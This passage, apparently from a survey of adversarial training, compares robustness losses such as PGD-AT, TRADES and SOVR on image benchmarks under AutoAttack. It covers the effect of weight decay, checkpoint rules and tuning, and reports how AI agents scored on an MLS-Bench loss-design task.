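Rice, Wong and Kolter studied this effect in 2020 and recommended using PGD accuracy on held-out images to decide when to stop training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that in two later benchmarks, PGD-AT with early stopping matched almost every proposed improvement, including TRADES. The network released by Rice and colleagues has 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% under AutoAttack, slightly better than the published TRADES network on both measures. However, it is also twice as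 wide, so this comparison alone is not conclusive. The earlier tests by Ma and colleagues support the benchmark result, with early-stopped PGD-AT and TRADES only 0.2 points apart.

Comparing networks at their last checkpoints rather than their best ones favours TRADES. In Zi and colleagues' 300-epoch runs, PGD-AT lost 3.7 points of AutoAttack accuracy from best to last checkpoint, and TRADES lost 1.9.

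But early stopping can't be the full explanation. Pang and colleagues noticed that TRADES already used early stopping, and that the PGD-AT networks of Rice and colleagues were much more robust than Mądry's even without it, so they looked for other differences.

### Weight decay and other neglected settings

Pang and colleagues compared the training settings of 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, the batch size from 32 to 256 and the initial learning rate from 0.01 to 0.3. Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero during training, was set to 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005.

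TRADES and the PGD-AT of Rice and colleagues differed in at least three such details:

- TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005.
- The TRADES attack started from Gaussian noise, and the other from uniform noise across the whole budget.
- During the attack, TRADES ran batch normalisation in evaluation mode, which rescales a layer's values with averages stored during training. Rice and colleagues used training mode, which takes the averages from the current batch.

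Weight decay mattered most. With PGD-AT on a WRN-34-10, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 86%, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have had no reason to change the setting. The next table compares the paper's PGD-AT and TRADES runs, both at 8/255 with batch normalisation in training mode. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy.

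| Weight decay | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 86.14% / 48.72% | 84.50% / 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% / 52.19% | 84.04% / 53.83% |

TRADES is more robust than PGD-AT in both rows, by 2.2 and 1.6 points. But PGD-AT with the larger weight decay beats TRADES with the smaller one on both clean accuracy and robustness, so a comparison that used different weight decays for the two losses could have favored either one. Under ten-step PGD, TRADES leads by 2.5 points in the first row and 0.8 in the second, far less than its 9.6-point lead in the original comparison under twenty steps.

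Pang and colleagues suggest that a smaller weight decay makes the network learn faster at first but overfit sooner. This doesn't fully explain the larger value's advantage, since they picked the best checkpoint of each run, and the larger value still did better when they lowered the learning rate before overfitting began. Plots of the decision boundary around individual images showed wider margins with the larger value.

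Other settings had smaller effects. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by about one to two points across six architectures and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points. At its best setting, mild label smoothing raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 or 0.8 points. Switching from the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 4.5 points, though Adam was tested at only one initial learning rate.

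One test shows how the choice of attack can hide a loss of robustness. Some methods stop the training attack once it succeeds. On a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD by less than one point, but it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.9 to 2.6 points.

Their TRADES experiments also give a rough idea of how much separate runs differ. They trained several configurations twice, once with a perturbation budget of 0.031 and once with 8/255, which is only about 1% larger. Within each pair, AutoAttack accuracy differed by −0.3 to +0.8 points. Most of that difference is probably chance, and many of the gains claimed for new losses are no larger.

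### Nine losses with one recipe

Kanai and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained with each loss three times, using a ten-step attack at 8/255, and averaged the results. The "wide" column is for a WRN-34-10, and the other columns are for a ResNet-18.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 wide, AutoAttack | SVHN AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
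|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 81.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 53.0% | 23.7% |
| MART | 78.3% | 46.9% | 50.4% | 46.9% | 49.2% | 23.9% |
| MMA | 85.5% | 37.2% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 18.4% |
| GAIRAT | 78.7% | 37.7% | 41.8% | 37.6% | 52.0% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 79.5% | 39.6% | 43.3% | 41.2% | 46.5% | 16.7% |
| EWAT | 82.8% | 48.2% | 51.6% | 47.6% | 54.2% | 23.5% |
| TRADES | 82.5% | 48.8% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 53.8% | 23.2% |
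| SOVR | 81.9% | 49.4% | 53.1% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 24.3% |
| TSOVR | 81.4% | 49.8% | 53.3% | 49.9% | 51.6% | 24.6% |

MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL score below PGD-AT in every AutoAttack column. MMA has the highest clean accuracy on all the datasets, but GAIRAT and MAIL are also less accurate than PGD-AT on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

The other six losses are within 2.9 points of each other on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, but their order changes on CIFAR-100. TRADES falls from third place to last among the six, half a point below PGD-AT, while MART moves above PGD-AT. The three TRADES runs on CIFAR-100 differed by only about 0.1 points, so an occasional seed with masked gradients probably doesn't explain the drop. TRADES was also 0.8 points more accurate than PGD-AT on clean CIFAR-100 images, so a larger penalty weight might have put it back above PGD-AT in robustness.

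Three runs are not enough to separate the closest results. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, SOVR leads TRADES by 0.6 points, and each has a standard deviation of 0.3. A t-test on those rounded figures gives a p-value of about 0.07, and Kanai and colleagues call the two comparable. SOVR's 1.4-point lead over PGD-AT is much clearer.

Two choices by Kanai and colleagues may have tilted the comparison. They selected checkpoints by accuracy on the test images under ten-step PGD. As in the unstable TRADES runs, this can favour checkpoints where PGD fails, so GAIRAT and MAIL might have looked somewhat better with a different rule. They also tuned SOVR's settings for each dataset, and on CIFAR-10 they reported the share of hard images that gave the best AutoAttack accuracy.

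Two groups can get different results even with a shared recipe. Here MAIL is 8.4 points less robust than PGD-AT on a ResNet-18. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who proposed MAIL, measured a difference of 0.7 points with the same kind of network and AutoAttack. Both groups found that MAIL does not improve on PGD-AT, but how far it falls short is uncertain.

Kanai and colleagues also add clean and robust accuracy and report that SOVR has the highest sum in almost all settings. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, though, the sums for EWAT, SOVR, TRADES and TSOVR are within 0.3 points of each other. On CIFAR-100, MMA has the highest sum but is the second least robust loss in that column. The sum weights clean and robust accuracy equally, which few users would want at every level of accuracy.

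### More data and larger networks

Extra training images have a much larger effect than any of these losses. With a million generated images, PGD-AT reached 59.3% under AutoAttack on a WRN-28-10, compared with 51.9% for the WRN-34-10 in the table. The recipe also changed, so the images may not account for all of the 7.4-point difference. Among the networks trained with generated images, PGD-AT and SOVR differed by only 1.6 points. SOVR had 88.1% clean accuracy, two points more than TRADES.

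Larger networks help less. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues developed a strong TRADES recipe without extra data. It trains for 400 epochs, averages the network's weights during training and replaces ReLU with SiLU. A WRN-28-10 trained this way reaches 55.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, two points more than the deeper original TRADES network. A WRN-70-16 reaches 57.05%.

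### Adversarial comp-sum losses

The same recipe served for one of the most careful tests of a replacement for TRADES. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, studied a family of losses that contains cross-entropy and built a robust version of it. Write $u$ for the sum of $e^{z_k-z_y}$ over the wrong classes $k$, and $m(x)$ for the list of gaps $z_y-z_k$ between the true logit and each wrong one. With their default scaling, the loss is

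$$\frac{(1+u)^{1-\tau}-1}{1-\tau}+\nu\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m(x+\delta)-m(x)\big\|_2$$

As $\tau$ approaches 1, the first term becomes ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The experiments used $\tau=0.4$, and other common values gave similar results. The second term penalises changes in the logit gaps. It is close to the penalty in adversarial logit pairing, but adding the same constant to every logit has no effect, the distance is not squared, and the adversarial example is chosen to maximise the penalty itself.

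In the running three-class example, the gaps are 1.67 and 2.77 on the clean image and 0.22 and 1.61 on the perturbed copy. The penalty is therefore $\sqrt{1.45^2+1.16^2}=1.86$ at $\nu=1$, and the first term is 0.24.

Mao and colleagues derive a bound on robust error for the loss from the $\rho$-margin loss discussed in the section on the theory of TRADES. The derivation requires $\nu$ to be at least $\sqrt{K-1}/\rho$ for $K$ classes. With ten classes and $\rho=1$, $\nu$ must be at least 3, but their experiments used $\nu=1$ by default, so the bound doesn't cover the loss they trained. The bound also compares the loss with the lowest value of a different, smaller loss, so minimising the loss need not bring the bound to zero.

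The results are good all the same. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Data and network | TRADES | Adversarial comp-sum | Gain, PGD | Gain, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% / 55.19% | 84.50% / 55.79% | 1.36 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21% / 56.70% | 85.59% / 57.41% | 1.38 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34% / 57.05% | 86.16% / 57.77% | 1.45 | 0.72 |
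| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% / 29.93% | 63.10% / 31.05% | 2.37 | 1.12 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03% / 57.84% | 93.98% / 58.13% | 1.96 | 0.29 |

The comp-sum loss improved both clean and robust accuracy in every row. The standard deviations under AutoAttack are at most 0.23 points, so most of the gains are probably not due to chance. The PGD column reports accuracy under a 40-step attack on a margin loss, which was also used to select the checkpoints. About half of the gain under that attack disappeared under AutoAttack, and on SVHN most of it did.

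Mao and colleagues say their TRADES figures reproduce those of Gowal and colleagues, so it is unclear whether they retrained the baseline. They also say that no alternative loss had beaten that recipe without extra data. Zhong later included the results in the thesis on consistency.

### A controlled test of margin losses

Brooks and colleagues tested which parts of DyART, the complex margin loss, make networks robust by adding pieces of it to the simpler loss of Elsayed and colleagues. They used a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 throughout.

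| Loss | Clean accuracy | APGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With a period of ordinary training first | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With that and the exponential loss from DyART | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With a more exact margin estimate | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The variant with 49.26% looks far more robust than DyART under APGD but has almost no robustness under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues conclude from the APGD column that the initial period of ordinary training and the exponential loss are effective, but it is more likely that both made the network harder to attack with cross-entropy gradients. The low score of the more exact margin estimate likewise doesn't show that the estimate is useless, because none of the variants was robust enough for it to make a measurable difference.

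The study attributes DyART's success to its more accurate margin gradient. This is plausible, but DyART differs from the variants in several ways. The study also has no PGD-AT network, so it doesn't show how DyART compares with the usual baseline.

The criterion for choosing settings mattered as much as the loss. The DyART figures above come from the settings with the best robust accuracy on validation images. The settings with the best clean accuracy gave 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0.01% under AutoAttack.

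### Losses designed by AI agents

One of the 140 tasks in *MLS-Bench*, a benchmark for AI agents, is to improve adversarial training under the l-infinity norm. The agent sees working code for ordinary training, PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation. The benchmark then tests the agent's method on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 with two architectures, and on CIFAR-100.

The benchmark's rules are stricter than those of most papers. An agent can edit only the part of the code under study, and every method shares the same locked settings, such as the number of epochs. Before a task enters the benchmark, each baseline has to reproduce its published performance, and any scaled-down experiment has to preserve the published ranking of the baselines. Preserving the ranking is sensible in general but awkward for this subject, because a published ranking may have come from unequal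 recipes or a weak attack, and the rules should then allow a fair experiment to overturn it.

On each metric, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The main results are averages over eight tasks on trustworthy machine learning, which also cover attacks, privacy and poisoned data. The best human methods average 45.6. The best of the five agents, GPT-5.4, scored 31.8 on its first attempt and 39.4 after revisions, and the other four finished between 26.2 and 33.5. These averages are only weak evidence about loss design, because it is a small part of what they measure.

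Each agent could run at most three experiments per task, and stronger models have appeared since, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines they had seen, as in the two losses described earlier.

### Where each loss stands

The table lists AutoAttack results from studies that trained a loss and its baseline under the same or similar settings. Each range covers the datasets and networks in one study. The studies use different baselines, so the rows can't be ranked against each other.

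| Loss | Baseline | Change in AutoAttack accuracy, points | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | PGD-AT | −0.5 to +3.8 | Kanai and colleagues |
| SOVR | PGD-AT | +0.6 to +2.9 | Kanai and colleagues |
| EWAT | PGD-AT | −0.3 to +2.0 | Kanai and colleagues |
| MART | PGD-AT | −1.5 to +1.3 | Kanai and colleagues |
| MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL | PGD-AT | −10.8 to −3.9 | Kanai and colleagues |
| Gradient penalty, smooth activations | Adversarial training | −4.5 to −2.6 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
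| TSOVR | TRADES | +0.4 to +1.4 | Kanai and colleagues |
| Adversarial comp-sum | TRADES | +0.3 to +1.1 | Mao and colleagues |
| Decoupled KL | TRADES | +0.4 to +1.6 | Cui and colleagues |
| Fisher–Rao distance | TRADES | −0.7 to +1.0 | Picot and colleagues |
| RSLAD, suitable teacher | TRADES | +2.0 to +2.8 | Zi and colleagues |

Distillation gives the largest gain over TRADES, but it needs a robust teacher, and a badly chosen teacher can make the student less robust than one trained with TRADES alone. The logit-pairing losses are missing from this comparison because their main tests came before AutoAttack.

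TRADES is still the usual starting point for strong recipes, including the one that Cui and colleagues modified with decoupled KL. *MLS-Bench* and *SORA* used it as a baseline in 2026. Researchers have spent years tuning recipes around TRADES, so its popularity doesn't prove that it is the best loss.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Most papers already use the same data, architecture and budget for every loss. The experiments above suggest several further conditions.

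- **Training settings.** Weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, batch size, optimiser, batch-normalisation mode and weight averaging all need to match. Weight decay alone moved PGD-AT by 5.8 points.
- **Checkpoints.** The same stopping rule has to apply to every loss, on images outside the test set. If a loss might mask gradients, the rule should include an attack without gradients.
- **Tuning.** Each loss needs the same number of trials for its own weights. It is not enough to tune the new loss and run the baseline with default values.
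- **Runs.** Differences below one point need several seeds for each loss, with the spread reported.
- **Attack.** AutoAttack is the minimum, and a loss that changes the logits in an unusual way also needs an attack designed for it.

Identical settings can still be unfair if they suit one method better than the others. Pang and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.0005, the best value for ReLU networks, made networks with some other activation functions much worse, so they used a tenth of that value for those networks. A new loss may similarly need its own weight decay. The fairest procedure is to search the same range of settings for every loss and report the best result of each, but this multiplies the compute needed for training.

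In the matched runs of Pang and colleagues with a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES was 1.6 points more robust than PGD-AT but 2.0 points less accurate on clean images. To tell whether TRADES is better or only at a different point on the same trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, one would have to vary $\beta$ until the clean accuracies match and then compare robustness.
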